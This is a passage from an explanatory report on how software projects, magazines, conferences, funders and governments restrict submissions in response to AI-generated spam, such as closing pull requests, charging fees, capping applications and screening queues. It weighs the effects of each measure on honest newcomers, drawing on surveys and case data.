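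These counts do not show how common such rules are across open-source software. The two surveys overlap, because Robles and German included policies that Hora and Robbes had collected earlier. Both surveys favour famous projects. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, similarly studied 67 highly visible projects, some of which had suspended outside pull requests or moved to a different hosting site. Written policies also leave out what maintainers do without a rule.

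### What reviewers say they look for

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people from 31 countries with code-review experience about pull requests that seemed largely AI-written. Most had reviewed at least ten such requests. Few rejected AI-written code outright, but only 19.2% said they applied the same entry criteria to all code, regardless of who or what wrote it.

Before starting a detailed review, 66.5% of respondents wanted the automated tests to pass and 56.9% wanted a clear description. The most common reason for postponing a request was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 64.9% selected. About half postponed very large requests that the author had not split up, and about half postponed behaviour changes that lacked tests.

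Reviewers in the survey also rated how much various signals influenced the credibility of an AI-assisted request from a newcomer. This table gives the share who called each signal highly or extremely influential.

| Signal | Share of reviewers |
|---|---|
| Professional response to the first feedback | 82.4% |
| Evidence of testing beyond "it works for me" | 81.2% |
| Suitable scope | 77.8% |
| Response to failed tests or bot comments | 71.5% |
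| Active GitHub profile | 23.4% |
| Stated intention to contribute more | 21.3% |

This is encouraging for newcomers, who can test their code and answer questions without a reputation. It also differs from Freelancer.com, where employers seem to have relied more on past work once AI made cover letters easy to write. A code reviewer can exchange several messages with a stranger before deciding, while an employer with dozens of applications may not reply at all.

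When respondents suspected a "drive-by" request, in which a newcomer sends AI-written code and does not engage further, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change. About 38% wanted newcomers to discuss the issue before sending code, and a third would hold them to a stricter standard than established contributors. Only 12.6% would close a request that looked like unmodified AI output.

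Newcomers whose own work is mistaken for AI output would also lose some of the mentoring that makes a first pull request worth sending. When asked how their communication had changed, 54 of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer said that they were more direct or taught less when reviewing AI-written pull requests. One described reviewing human-written pull requests as a matter of empathy and explanation, and reviewing AI-written ones as "purely transactional".

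### Stated and actual behaviour

The reviewers surveyed favored more lenient treatment than projects' rules and records show. Closing pull requests was their least popular option for handling suspected drive-by newcomers, but it is the most common countermeasure in the policies that Hora and colleagues read. Rahman and colleagues suggest that individuals may prefer to leave newcomers a way to contribute, while projects with many submissions adopt harsher rules. They add that respondents may also have chosen answers because they sounded fair.

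The survey may also underrepresent maintainers who are too busy to read strangers' code, since they probably don't have time for a long questionnaire either. The researchers had public email addresses for 3,873 developers and also advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses.

Reviewers value a good response to feedback most as a signal, but newcomers can show this only after receiving some. If a maintainer closes their request within hours without a comment, they never get the chance. The reviewers were probably thinking of strangers whose work they had already begun to read, but the records of flagged requests include many that maintainers dismissed at a glance.

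The July 2026 study's separate survey of 229 people who work on open-source software suggests which checks they are likely to adopt. The most popular were automated quality tests (73%) and closing requests without review when they show obvious warning signs, such as drastic rewrites (71%). Only 39% favoured verifying identity or requiring an endorsement, as in Vouch. Bringing in more people to sort and review submissions would turn nobody away, but it was the least popular option, at 34%. The researchers warn that the defences that take little effort may affect rough first attempts most, and that a project can look healthy for years while it loses its future maintainers.

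### tldraw closes its doors

tldraw, which makes software for drawing and whiteboards, went further than nearly all of these projects. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close pull requests from outside contributors. The rule makes no judgment about the person or the code, so nobody suffers a false accusation, but it stops every newcomer who wants to contribute code.

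Ruiz (2026) explains in *Stay away from my trash!* that bad pull requests had become hard to recognise. They looked good and passed the tests, but the contributors ignored the project's template, abandoned large changes and had often sent dozens of requests to other projects. Some requests fixed bugs that did not exist. Ruiz traced these to his own AI tool, which turned his hasty notes into professional-looking issues and sometimes invented a problem that a stranger's AI tool then solved. Ruiz could have seen that such an issue made no sense by reading it, but an outsider lacked the knowledge to do so.

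He does not object to AI-written code, which his own team produces. He argues that reviewing outside code was worthwhile when code was hard to write and careless work was easy to spot. Now that his team can produce the code itself and bad work looks like good work, he thinks the value of outside code is "probably less than zero". He would rather have outsiders report problems and discuss designs.

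The argument is strong if a pull request's only value is its code, but it leaves out the value of training a future contributor, Zig's main reason for reviewing first requests. The two projects have different needs because a company with paid staff can hire its next developers, while a volunteer project may have to find them among strangers.

Ruiz's own history supports both sides. In one of his first big open-source contributions, he tried to add new arrowheads to Excalidraw, another drawing tool. The maintainers closed his pull request the next day and pointed him to their rule that contributors should discuss an issue first. He stayed, worked through the design with them, and eventually got a new request merged. He concludes that the discussion mattered and that writing the final code was almost a formality. But a newcomer who worked through a design with tldraw's maintainers today could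 not submit the final code. They would still learn from the discussion, but they would miss the review and the public record of a merged change, which could help them at the next project.

### GitHub's new controls

Ruiz described the closure as the best option at least until GitHub gave projects better control over who can contribute. GitHub has since added controls that let a project limit pull requests to its collaborators, turn them off or temporarily restrict certain users. Since June 2026, a project can also cap the number of open requests from each person who can't change the code directly. Limiting requests to collaborators has the same effect on newcomers as tldraw's rule.

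GitHub made the controls optional because it recognises that they can stop well-meaning first-time contributors, but it gives no figures on how many they have stopped. Maintainers decide whether to use them, and they have to deal with bad requests but see little of what their projects lose when a good newcomer goes elsewhere.

GitHub is also exploring a rule that a pull request must be linked to an existing issue. This might not stop much slop, because two thirds of the flagged requests that Raskin and colleagues studied already linked to an issue, as did the requests that annoyed Ruiz. An AI agent can find an open issue in seconds, while a newcomer who has noticed a small error would have to write one first.

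Another planned feature would let maintainers delete pull requests to clear spam from a project's pages, but this would also delete the evidence of wrong refusals. Seven of the flagged requests that Raskin and colleagues had collected disappeared from GitHub before the team could read and classify them.

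## Case reports of fees, submission caps and closed submissions

tldraw's founder explained in public why he had closed the project to outside code. A magazine, a conference, a research funder and two governments have also left detailed accounts of restricting submissions. Case reports like these can show that a rule harms honest people, and how it does so. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody picked the cases at random and the press mostly covers venues in trouble. Ireland's record is more useful because officials there counted requests before and after a fee.

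### Clarkesworld closes to stories

Clarkesworld, an American online science fiction and fantasy magazine, pays 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, so a sale earns the writer $120 to $2,640. It is one of the few paying magazines open to new writers, according to a news report reposted on the Nexa mailing list.

Clarkesworld normally receives about 1,100 submissions a month, and its editor, Neil Clarke, used to reject ten or so of them for plagiarism. In February 2023 he banned more than 500 people, Quartz reported. Willison (2023) quotes Clarke's figure that 38% of that month's submissions were spam that led to bans. Few venues can state their spam share this confidently, but Clarke could because the stories were easy to recognise. He told Fortune (2023) that they were "not skillfully written".

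Clarke found that well-known magazines that were always open received the most spam, while those with short submission windows or lower pay received less. The same qualities that made Clarkesworld valuable to an unknown writer therefore also attracted spammers. Other magazines had the same problem. Submissions to *Asimov's Science Fiction* rose from about 700 a month to 1,088, according to the Chicago Review of Books (2024).

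On 20 February Clarke stopped accepting stories. In a series of tweets he rejected most of the alternatives. A submission fee would drive away too many genuine authors. Identity-checking services were too expensive and did not cover every country, so using one would amount to banning some countries. The same objection applies to blocking the regions that send the most spam. He could easily have limited submissions to people who had submitted before, but he would not shut out new authors, whom he considered essential to the field. arXiv's later rule that review papers must first pass peer review elsewhere has a similar effect on newcomers.

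A fee might also have deterred talented beginners more than spammers. Clarke traced the spam to online videos promising easy money from ChatGPT. A spammer who believes such a video and thinks he has a one-in-ten chance of selling a 5,000-word story for $600 would expect to make $60, so he would pay a $5 fee. A talented beginner who thinks her chance is one in 200 would expect $3 and might keep her money. A fee therefore favors people who are confident as well as people who can afford it, at least until spammers learn how rarely they succeed.

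Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023 after a short closure. At the usual submission rate, each closed week delayed about 250 genuine stories. Most writers could wait or try other magazines, although these were also receiving more spam.

Futurism reported that by 2024 a spam filter Clarke had built was "holding things at bay". But Clarke also said he had to consider every submission, because no detector was good enough to do it for him. Both could be true if the filter only decides what he reads first. A wrongly flagged writer would then wait longer but still be read.

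### curl stops paying for security reports

Clarkesworld could not stop paying writers without harming them, but curl could end its payments for reports of security flaws, which began in April 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), by the project's lead developer, reports 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 per flaw. But in 2025, fewer than one report in twenty described a real vulnerability.

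Some of the other reports were presumably honest mistakes, since a beginner can easily take a harmless bug for a security flaw. Stenberg suspected many reporters of bad faith. According to a summary by LinuxBot, in *Stenberg*, he wrote that they twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and rarely helped to improve curl, and that the reports took "a serious mental toll". He told a Swedish news site, quoted by Tsai, that the project had to slow the flood "in order not to drown".

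A report that takes five minutes to generate and has a one-in-200 chance of earning $1,150 is worth almost $6 to the sender, while the maintainers lose hours. Removing the reward takes away that gain without making it harder for honest people to report bugs. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl still welcomes valid reports from anyone, although it no longer pays for them or helps researchers get rewards from other sources.

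The best argument against the change is that the bounty, as Stenberg says, attracted skilled researchers and made curl better. A researcher with a salary may keep reporting flaws for the credit, but a student who spends two weeks looking for one flaw may need the $1,150 and may now spend that time on a project that still pays bounties.

By October 2026, invented flaws had largely disappeared from Stenberg's queue while accurate reports kept coming, so curl does not seem to have lost good reports overall. But AI tools also became much better at finding real flaws in the same months, which could explain both results even if ending the rewards had no effect. Comparing curl with similar projects that kept paying would help separate the two causes. Even then, a steady total could include fewer reports from students who needed the money and more from well-equipped professionals.

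### A conference charges for additional papers

IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference, tried to charge only people who submit more than one paper. Its announcement, *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), attributes less careful matching of reviewers to papers, thinner discussions and fewer constructive reviews to growing submission numbers. Each submission costs $100, but the fee is waived for a "primary paper", a paper whose authors appear on no other submission.

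This rule suits an independent researcher with a single paper and no co-authors about as well as any entry check could. She pays nothing, needs no sponsor and does not have to prove that she is poor. The rule also avoids the main problem with a flat fee, which is that it burdens poorer authors most.

A newcomer can still have to pay if a coauthor has other submissions. Suppose a professor writes one paper with each of four students. The professor is an author on all four papers, so none is primary and the group owes $400, although each student has submitted only once. A well-funded laboratory will easily cover this, but if nobody else pays, each student owes $100 for a first paper.

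The fee also jumps for small research groups. An author with one paper pays nothing, but a second submission removes the waiver from the first, so two papers cost $200. A co-author can trigger the charge without telling the others. The announcement mentions no reduction for authors who can't pay.

*Want Better ML Reviews?* raised the problem of fees that are too low to deter some authors and too high for others, and IJCAI-ECAI's design only partly solves it. A company laboratory that sends 30 papers would pay $3,000, which is very little compared with its researchers' salaries, while a pair of students at a poor university might drop their second paper because of the fee.

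IJCAI-ECAI spends all the fee revenue on its reviewers, and it offered those in its gold, silver and bronze tiers a benefit on early registration. The benefit gives reviewers a reason to do good work, but newcomers who haven't been asked to review can't earn it. The organisers promised to assess the results and change the scheme if necessary. A useful assessment would count both the single-paper authors who paid because of a co-author and the papers that the fee discouraged.

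### Australia's freedom-of-information bill

Freedom-of-information laws let people ask public bodies for documents. Australian federal agencies and ministers received 43,456 such requests in the year to June 2025, 25% more than the year before. In the year to June 2024, officials spent over a million hours on requests at a cost of A$86.2 million, or about 29 hours and A$2,500 per request.

In September 2025 the government introduced a bill to reduce this work. It would have allowed application fees, required applicants to give their full names, and let agencies refuse requests that needed more than 40 hours. Later regulations would have set the fee, which the government intended to be broadly in line with state fees of about A$30 to A$58. Requests for one's own personal information, about three quarters of the total, would have stayed free, and the regulations would have had to include a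 waiver for financial hardship.

Ministers justified the bill partly by citing bots. Health minister Mark Butler told reporters the government was sure that AI bots had generated many of the anonymous requests (Rintoul, *Labor’s blame of ‘AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs’ for FOI attack*). Officials could not support this claim at the Senate inquiry. Home Affairs, one of the largest departments, said it did not collect data on bots and had no figures.

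The government's example was nearly 600 requests to eSafety, the online safety regulator, that came from an automated generator. According to a Parliament of Australia briefing, the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, said it had built the generator as a web form to help people obtain documents about their own name or social media handle. Six hundred requests are less than 2% of a year's total, and these would probably have been free under the bill because people were asking for information about themselves.

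There was better evidence of a strain on officials. Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report, describes threats of violence and stalking against staff. It also records eSafety's statement that many of the requests it received in 2023–24 were part of a campaign to divert its resources. Agencies can ask to have a persistent abuser declared vexatious, but they must prove that one person sent the requests, which is hard if the requests are anonymous. The Attorney-General's Department said that some requests written with AI were long and so unclear that officials had to ask applicants several times what they wanted.

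The name rule would have helped against abusers who used their real names, but it was a weak defence against bots. Giving a false name in a request would not have been a criminal offence under the bill, so a spammer could have typed any name. An agency that doubted a name could have asked for proof of identity, and lying at that stage probably would have been an offence. An honest whistleblower would have had to choose between lying, revealing her identity and giving up the request.

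Several groups made this objection. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare charity, pointed to Robodebt, an unlawful government scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments. It argued that an official whose warnings had been ignored would be unlikely to file a request under her own name. The department replied that whistleblowers should use the separate law that protects them. After the committee's hearing, the government softened the rule so that a journalist or community group could request non-personal documents for someone without naming them. A whistleblower would still have needed to find an intermediary she trusted, much as a new arXiv author has to find an endorser.

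Most critics of the fee were journalists' organisations, lawyers and charities. The Australian Lawyers Alliance said that A$50 would not deter a hostile government or a large company, while a small news outlet may need hundreds of requests a year. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, warned that hardship waivers can be hard to get. A few submitters supported a nominal fee to stop automated requests.

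A fee can also identify applicants. Queensland's information commissioner told the committee that the state's existing fee had been effective in avoiding the risks of anonymous applications, presumably because most payments show who paid. A fee would therefore burden whistleblowers even if they could easily afford it.

If the fee had been A$50 and applied to a quarter of the 43,456 requests, it would have raised about A$540,000 a year, less than 1% of what the system costs. It could have saved a substantial amount only by discouraging requests. The department said it did not intend to deter people seeking information, but the information commissioner's office expected fewer requests for non-personal documents.

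Australia's lower house passed the bill on 6 November 2025, but the government withdrew it from the Senate on 5 March 2026, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025). SBS's *Government's controversial freedom of information reforms dropped after broad opposition* reported that the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, said the bill lacked the votes and that the government would bring reforms back. In October 2026 independent senators were trying to stop the government from using legal costs to deter requests, according to The Point's *‘Financial coercion’*. The bill never took effect, so the harms its critics described are predictions.

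During the inquiry, Greens senator David Shoebridge asked why departments did not put a CAPTCHA on their online forms. Officials answered that requests also arrive by post and email. The information commissioner's guidelines already suggest a bot check on forms but tell agencies to accept requests made in other ways. Following both parts of the guidelines would let a blind applicant avoid the CAPTCHA, but bots could also send requests by email.

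### What a €15 fee did in Ireland

Ireland had already tried what Australia proposed. From July 2003 a request for non-personal information cost €15, an internal review of a refusal €75 and an appeal to the information commissioner €150. Requests for personal information remained free. *Review of the Operation of the Freedom of Information (Amendment) Act 2003* (O'Reilly, 2004) reported the effects, using monthly figures that the information commissioner, Emily O'Reilly, collected from 37 public bodies.

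Her headline figure is that non-personal requests fell by 75% between the first quarters of 2003 and 2004. This overstates the effect, because requests had surged in early 2003, partly in response to the proposed law. The last column of the table uses 2002 as a fairer starting point.

| Requests | Early 2003 to early 2004 | 2002 to early 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-personal requests | −75% | −60% |
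| Journalists' requests to government departments | −84% | −70% |
| Requests by members of parliament | −74% | About the same |
| Personal requests (free) | Not stated | About the same |

The personal requests, which were free, are a rough comparison group. They stayed near their 2002 level, so a general loss of interest in the law can't explain the fall in the others. But the government had also narrowed the right to some documents three months before the fee began, and people may have stopped asking because they expected refusals. O'Reilly thought this expectation was one reason for the decline. The 60% fall is therefore the combined effect of the fee and the narrower law.

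The government had wanted the fee to discourage "serial" requesters. O'Reilly did not believe that it had removed 2,000 serial or vexatious requests a year from these 37 bodies, and the table supports her view. Members of parliament made requests at the same rate as before, while journalists made less than a third as many, although most had employers who could have paid €15. A journalist who sends ten exploratory requests in the hope of one story has to pay €150 and probably discuss each request with an editor. The fee seems to have deterred people who weren't sure in advance that a request would be worthwhile, and newcomers to any venue are similarly unsure about their submissions.

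Only 8 of 631 requests (1.3%) received the reduced fee at the 16 bodies that supplied figures. Holders of a medical card, which entitles people on low incomes to free health care, paid €10 instead of €15. About a third of the population had a card, and the finance minister had expected a substantial share of requests to qualify.

One possible reason is that people with medical cards rarely requested non-personal documents even when these were free, but nobody recorded who held a card before July 2003. Others may not have known about the discount, or may have disliked showing proof of low income to save €5. The remaining €10 may also have been too much. The figure can't show how many poor people the fee stopped, but it is a reason not to assume that a waiver solves the problem just because it exists.

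At O'Reilly's office, 50 applicants who had asked for a review of both personal and non-personal material dropped the non-personal part, presumably to avoid the €150 charge. Another 14 applications were invalid because they came without payment. By March 2004 the office had collected €15,125, far less than it had spent setting up the scheme.

Even a small charge can reduce requests. After Ontario, Canada, introduced fees in 1996, including an application fee worth about €3.10, requests fell by more than 20% and took about six years to recover. In Ireland, total requests, including free personal ones, fell by more than 50%. Ireland had both the larger fee and the larger fall, but comparing two places with different laws can't establish how demand depends on price.

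Ireland abolished the application fee in 2014. Requests rose by 38% in 2015, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Information Commissioner reports significant increase in FOI activity during 2015* (2016). By 2025 they were 65% above the 2014 level, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *2025 saw further increases in use of Freedom of Information*. The 2014 law also covered more public bodies, which accounts for part of the growth. But requests had also fallen when the fee was introduced, which makes it much more likely that the fee affected the number of requests.

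These percentages probably overstate the effect a €15 fee would have on a preprint server. A researcher with a finished paper has already spent months on it, whereas a citizen curious about a planning decision has put in no work before paying. A forum or a software project that receives small corrections is closer to the Irish case.

### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, limits the number of applications instead of charging for them. Since 25 September 2025 it has accepted at most six per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It also refuses to consider applications substantially developed by AI. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the NIH said that AI tools had enabled principal investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single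 round.

In 2024 only 1.3% of applicants submitted more applications than the cap of six, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). Submissions are usually spread this unevenly, with most people sending one or two and a few sending dozens, so a cap set well above the typical number restricts only those few. Like tldraw's closure, it also avoids false accusations.

The uneven spread also limits how many applications a cap can remove. If 13 of 1,000 applicants sent nine applications each and the rest sent two each, a cap of six would remove 39 of the 2,091 applications, less than 2%. The NIH's cap would remove more if several people sent 40 each, so its main value is probably in preventing a rise in the number of AI-assisted applicants.

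Newcomers rarely come near a cap of six, but it can still affect them through their collaborators. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025) explained to staff that the limit covers joint applications, in which several investigators share the lead. An early-career scientist often wants an established colleague as co-leader. Agreeing used to take only some of that colleague's time, but now it also uses one of their six places, so they may decline and keep the place for their own project. The NIH's 1.3% does not include newcomers who lose a partner this way.

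Resubmissions also count towards the limit. Applicants who need several attempts to learn what reviewers want therefore have fewer left for new ideas than practised applicants do, although six a year leaves room for this. arXiv's cap of two papers a month is tighter. An independent researcher with ten unposted papers written over a decade would need five months to submit them all, and longer if moderators rejected some.

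The NIH can reliably count each person's applications because applicants apply through an institution under their real names, whereas people on a forum can open several accounts. But applicants can put someone else's name on the form. This worry came up over a different NIH proposal, in June 2026, to limit how many grants one investigator may hold at a time. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports that supporters hoped the limit would create openings for less-established scientists but feared that laboratories would get around it by reassigning the role of principal investigator. Just over half of the supporters preferred a limit of two grants, while half of the opponents wanted no limit.

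A limit on grants held can help newcomers more directly than a limit on applications, because money that a large laboratory cannot take is available to somebody else. A limit on applications mainly saves reviewers time. Under either limit, a professor who has reached it may ask a junior colleague to lead the next project in name. For some juniors this would be a real promotion. Others would do what the professor tells them, as Idena's members did for their operators, and an application submitted in their name would use up one of the six they are allowed.

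## Designs that keep a way in for unknown newcomers

Neil Clarke turned down submission fees, identity checks and a rule favouring past authors because each would have kept new writers out of Clarkesworld. The filter he built instead is one of several designs meant to control spam while leaving strangers a way in. Venues already use most of these designs, but nobody seems to have measured their effect on newcomers, as Hill and Shaw did for account rules on wikis. Most of the evidence is reports from the people who run the venues.

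### Reading suspicious stories separately

*2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports that Clarkesworld received 14,805 stories in 2025, not counting those that led to bans. Each story first goes through an automated check that Clarke wrote. He keeps its criteria secret and changes them as the spam changes. Stories that pass go to the magazine's first readers, and suspicious ones go to a separate queue that only Clarke reads.

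Clarke treats every story in that queue as a possible mistake by the software. If he thinks the software was wrong, he moves the story to the main queue and looks at whether the filter needs adjusting. Clarkesworld has published some of these stories. He bans an author only when he is certain. If he is "only 99% convinced", he rejects the story and flags the author for closer attention next time.

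In May 2025 Clarke wrote that a misfiled story waited a few hours to a couple of weeks longer. The magazine has no monthly limit on acceptances, so a writer doesn't lose a place because of the delay. The check requires a lot of extra reading from Clarke and doesn't save time overall, but it keeps spam out of the team's daily reading. He says it has got the magazine through much worse surges than the one that closed it to submissions in 2023. The time spent on AI submissions has also interrupted the magazine's short submission windows for newcomers who write in other languages.

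The design has become harsher as the number of doubtful stories has grown. Monthly submissions rose by about 130 in 2025, and so did the number of stories that Clarke suspected but could not prove were AI-assisted. He now rejects these without much research and flags their authors, so an honest writer with slightly stiff prose could be refused on one reader's impression. Clarke says his data show no sign that false positives have affected final decisions, but the data can only include the mistakes he noticed. The magazine also forbids AI translation and assistance, so the writer who used AI to correct his English would be breaking its rules.

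### A shared pool of screeners

arXiv's newcomers have to find their own endorser. At bioRxiv, the venue finds the reader. Staff check each manuscript first, with software that looks for plagiarism and material already online. A volunteer scientist who leads a research group then considers whether the manuscript presents biological research and whether posting it could harm the public, bioRxiv (2022) explains. Authors do not need a sponsor, but their papers must contain data, which excludes a purely theoretical paper however good it is.

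The pool stops some spam. bioRxiv and its medical sister server medRxiv together turn away more than ten manuscripts a day that seem formulaic and may be AI-generated, according to infoDOCKET's *AI content is tainting preprints* (2025), which summarises a report in *Nature*. A few months later bioRxiv alone was receiving about 178 submissions a day, so the share turned away is probably around one in twenty. Nobody has published a count of the honest papers among those rejected.

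Wang proposes that preprint servers use central or rotating pools of this kind instead of making newcomers ask strangers for favours. The work might be manageable at arXiv. If a fifth of the 40,363 submissions in September 2026 came from newcomers, a pool would have had about 8,000 papers to read. At two minutes each, that is roughly 270 hours, or just under an hour a month for each of arXiv's 300 or so moderators. Two minutes may be enough to spot an obviously machine-generated paper, but not a fluent one with no substance. At ten minutes each, the load would be about four and a half hours a month per moderator. Either figure would be higher if newcomers also send a large share of the papers that arXiv refuses.

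### Small trial allowances

A venue can also limit how much strangers can submit until one of their submissions proves good. HackerOne, whose website passes reports of security flaws from outside researchers to software makers, has a detailed version of this. According to its *Signal Requirements*, each researcher has a score called Signal, based on their reports over the past 365 days. An organisation can set a minimum score from −1 to 7, or none. A minimum of 0, long the default, restricts only researchers whose recent record is negative on balance. A minimum of 1 requires a record of success. Only a minority of active researchers score above 3.

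A researcher below the minimum gets three trial reports to use across all the organisations whose minimum they miss. Once an organisation accepts any of their reports as a real flaw, the allowance returns to three. If they report a real flaw that somebody else had already reported, and the earlier report was not yet public, they get one trial back. A researcher who uses all three without success has to wait 90 days from the third report.

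Suppose a competent beginner has a one-in-three chance of being right with each report. The chance that at least one of their first three reports is right is 70%. For someone with a one-in-twenty chance, close to the rate curl saw in 2025, it is only 14%, rising to 46% if they send about a dozen reports over a year. The rule therefore lets good beginners through quickly, gives weaker ones time to improve, and limits how much of their work anyone has to read.

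The limit applies to each account, so a spammer with 100 accounts could send 300 reports before the first pause. The design therefore depends on something else that makes accounts hard to open in bulk. HackerOne gives no figures on how many beginners get past the trial stage.

The independent researcher who asked arXiv for a provisional route wanted something similar, with arXiv itself reviewing the submission. A preprint server could let each unknown author post one paper and allow a second only after a moderator had read the first. This would probably suit a newcomer with one finished paper better than HackerOne's rule suits a learner, because the newcomer needs to succeed only once.

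### Node.js and its second contact

The volunteers behind Node.js, software for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, received more than 30 security reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026. This was more than they could handle, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). They began to require a HackerOne Signal of at least 1, but at first let new researchers send a limited number of trial reports. They soon withdrew that exception, on 19 February.

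HackerOne tells organisations that raising the minimum never shuts anyone out completely, because people can still use their trial reports. Node.js may have found a stricter setting, or the rules may have changed since February.

Someone without a score can still reach the Node.js team. They have to join the Slack chat group of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports the project, look up the volunteers who handle security releases, and message one of them. Node.js' *Security Reporting* page still lists both the minimum score and this second route for people below it.

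For a student who has found a real flaw, this route may take only ten extra minutes, and he needs neither money nor a sponsor. But the messages are private, so outsiders can't check how many strangers write in or how many get an answer. The route also works partly because few spammers use it. If they started to, the volunteers would receive the same 30 reports a month in a less convenient place.

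### Discussion first, and tasks for beginners

Some software projects ask newcomers to describe a change before they write it. The newcomer posts a short proposal and sends code only if a maintainer accepts it. Robles and German found that many projects with such a rule also exempt trusted members from their AI rules.

Maintainers save time by reading a short proposal before agreeing to review a full change. Suppose 20 strangers want to change a project, a proposal takes three minutes to read, and a full review takes half an hour. If the maintainers accept five proposals, they spend an hour reading and two and a half hours reviewing. Reviewing all 20 changes would have taken ten hours. This works only if a maintainer decides which proposals to accept. Linking to an existing issue, as most of the flagged slop requests did, is not enough.

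The maintainers of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, have debated how much to ask of newcomers. Jake, who seems to sort more of the poor pull requests than anyone else, suggested requiring first-time contributors to write their code without AI (*Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*). Someone objected that some of SciPy's most valuable contributors show up only once. For example, a person who packages SciPy for other users may hit a bug, fix it and move on, and the rule might make them redo a fix they had already written with AI.

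The same person preferred asking everybody how they had come across the problem and why it mattered. An honest newcomer with a real problem can answer that in two sentences, without a track record or contacts. But a chatbot can invent an answer, and another participant pointed out that the people causing the trouble don't read the guidelines.

The debate also suggested that the size of a first submission can help a venue judge good faith. One participant's first contribution fixed two typos and took a whole afternoon because they were still learning the tools. They argued that two or three corrections in one document probably come from a person who is still learning, while 57 corrections across 32 documents probably come from a program. A small first submission is also quick to check, so a venue loses little by accepting it.

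Tasks reserved for beginners save time in the same way, because maintainers have already decided that the work is worth doing. GitHub is also considering counting sorting bug reports or improving documentation as evidence that a newcomer can be trusted, which would help people whose first useful contribution is not code.

### Vouching that strangers can ask for

Hashimoto launched Vouch in February 2026. It keeps a plain text file listing which users are vouched for and which are "denounced", meaning blocked. When someone opens a pull request, the software looks up their name and can close the request automatically if nobody has vouched for them. Hashimoto, writing as mitchellh in *Vouch*, explains that maintainers add a person by replying "vouch" to an issue or discussion the person has posted.

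A stranger can introduce herself in public and ask to be vouched for, instead of writing to one scientist after another as she would at arXiv. Projects can also turn off the vouching requirement and block only people on the denounced list, so newcomers can take part until they do something wrong.

How welcoming the vouching system is to newcomers depends on each project's maintainers. Willison (2026) reports in *Vouch* that Hashimoto lets each project decide who gets a vouch and how, saying "I'm not the value police for the world". A project that never answers introductions would be almost as closed as tldraw.

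Projects can also use each other's lists, so that a vouch from one project counts in several. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* describes this as a network of trust. Sharing lists helps a newcomer who has done one good piece of work, but it also helps a spammer, who only has to convince the most lenient project in the network. Mistaken denouncements spread through shared lists too, and the file format does not require maintainers to give a reason for a denouncement.

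Hashimoto calls Vouch experimental and names only his own project, Ghostty, as a user. Projects could fairly easily measure how well it works by counting how many people ask for a vouch, how many get an answer, and how many of those go on to contribute.

### SocArXiv's rules for independent researchers

In November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI to relieve its moderators. About three months later it published new rules. Its director, Philip Cohen, who helped write them, says that many independent researchers want to meet scholarly standards but need guidance, which the rules are meant to provide.

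SocArXiv lets new authors submit papers without an endorser or a university address. Its *Moderation Policy* (2025) requires the submitter to have a public profile at ORCID, a free register of researchers, under the same name as on the paper. Moderators read every paper before it appears, usually within three days if they are not too busy. If they refuse a paper, they give a reason, and the author can revise and resubmit it or appeal. They can review papers in seven languages, including Portuguese and Swedish, and may accept others with the help of automatic translation.

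The *AI Policy* (2026) allows authors to use AI for translation, copy-editing and data analysis, and to use dictation software, if they disclose it. This is better than Clarkesworld's ban for the writer who used AI to correct his English. He still has to trust that a moderator will believe him, because an "implausible" disclosure is a ground for rejection. Using paragraphs of AI text word for word is also a ground for rejection.

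SocArXiv also publishes the warning signs its moderators look for, such as fanciful equations, unsupported grand theories, and papers made up of many short sections and bullet points. An independent researcher can use the list to fix her paper before submitting it, but a spammer can use it too. The moderators expect language models to learn the rules and produce papers that follow them to the letter.

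SocArXiv's moderators may put a doubtful paper on hold and move on to those that look more human-written. This is much like Clarke's separate queue, but SocArXiv sets no time limit, so a paper could stay on hold for months without a refusal that its author could appeal. SocArXiv also refuses pseudonyms, so a critic of a hostile government would have to publish under her own name or go elsewhere. The archive has not yet reported how many papers it holds, how many appeals it receives or how many succeed.

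### Refundable deposits and waivers

A refundable deposit is meant to charge only people who waste reviewers' time. The newcomer pays before submitting and gets the money back if a reader decides the submission was made in good faith, even if the venue rejects it.

Suppose the deposit is $20, spammers lose it 95% of the time, and honest newcomers wrongly lose it 2% of the time. Each submission then costs a spammer $19 on average and an honest newcomer 40 cents. An ordinary fee would have to be $19 for everyone to discourage spammers as much. A deposit of this size would have deterred the sender of invented curl reports in the earlier example, who expected to earn almost $6 from each.

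A refundable deposit still shuts out a student without a payment card, and a $20 deposit shuts out someone with $15 in the bank. Payment companies may also charge for refunds. Because the venue keeps the money when it decides against an author, it has a reason to be strict, so someone with no financial interest in the outcome should hear disputes. These arguments are theoretical, and there seems to be no good measurement of how deposits affect newcomers at journals or software projects.

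A waiver helps only if people use it, and in Ireland very few did. IJCAI-ECAI's free primary paper needs no application, but where accounts are free, making everyone's first submission free gives a spammer one free submission per account. A venue could let people choose between paying a deposit and waiting in a slower queue, which would prevent much of the abuse without requiring proof of poverty.

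### Reserved places and lotteries

When reviewers can't read everything, they may start with the names they know. A venue can prevent this by reserving part of its reading time for newcomers and choosing among them at random. This is only a proposal for the venues discussed here.

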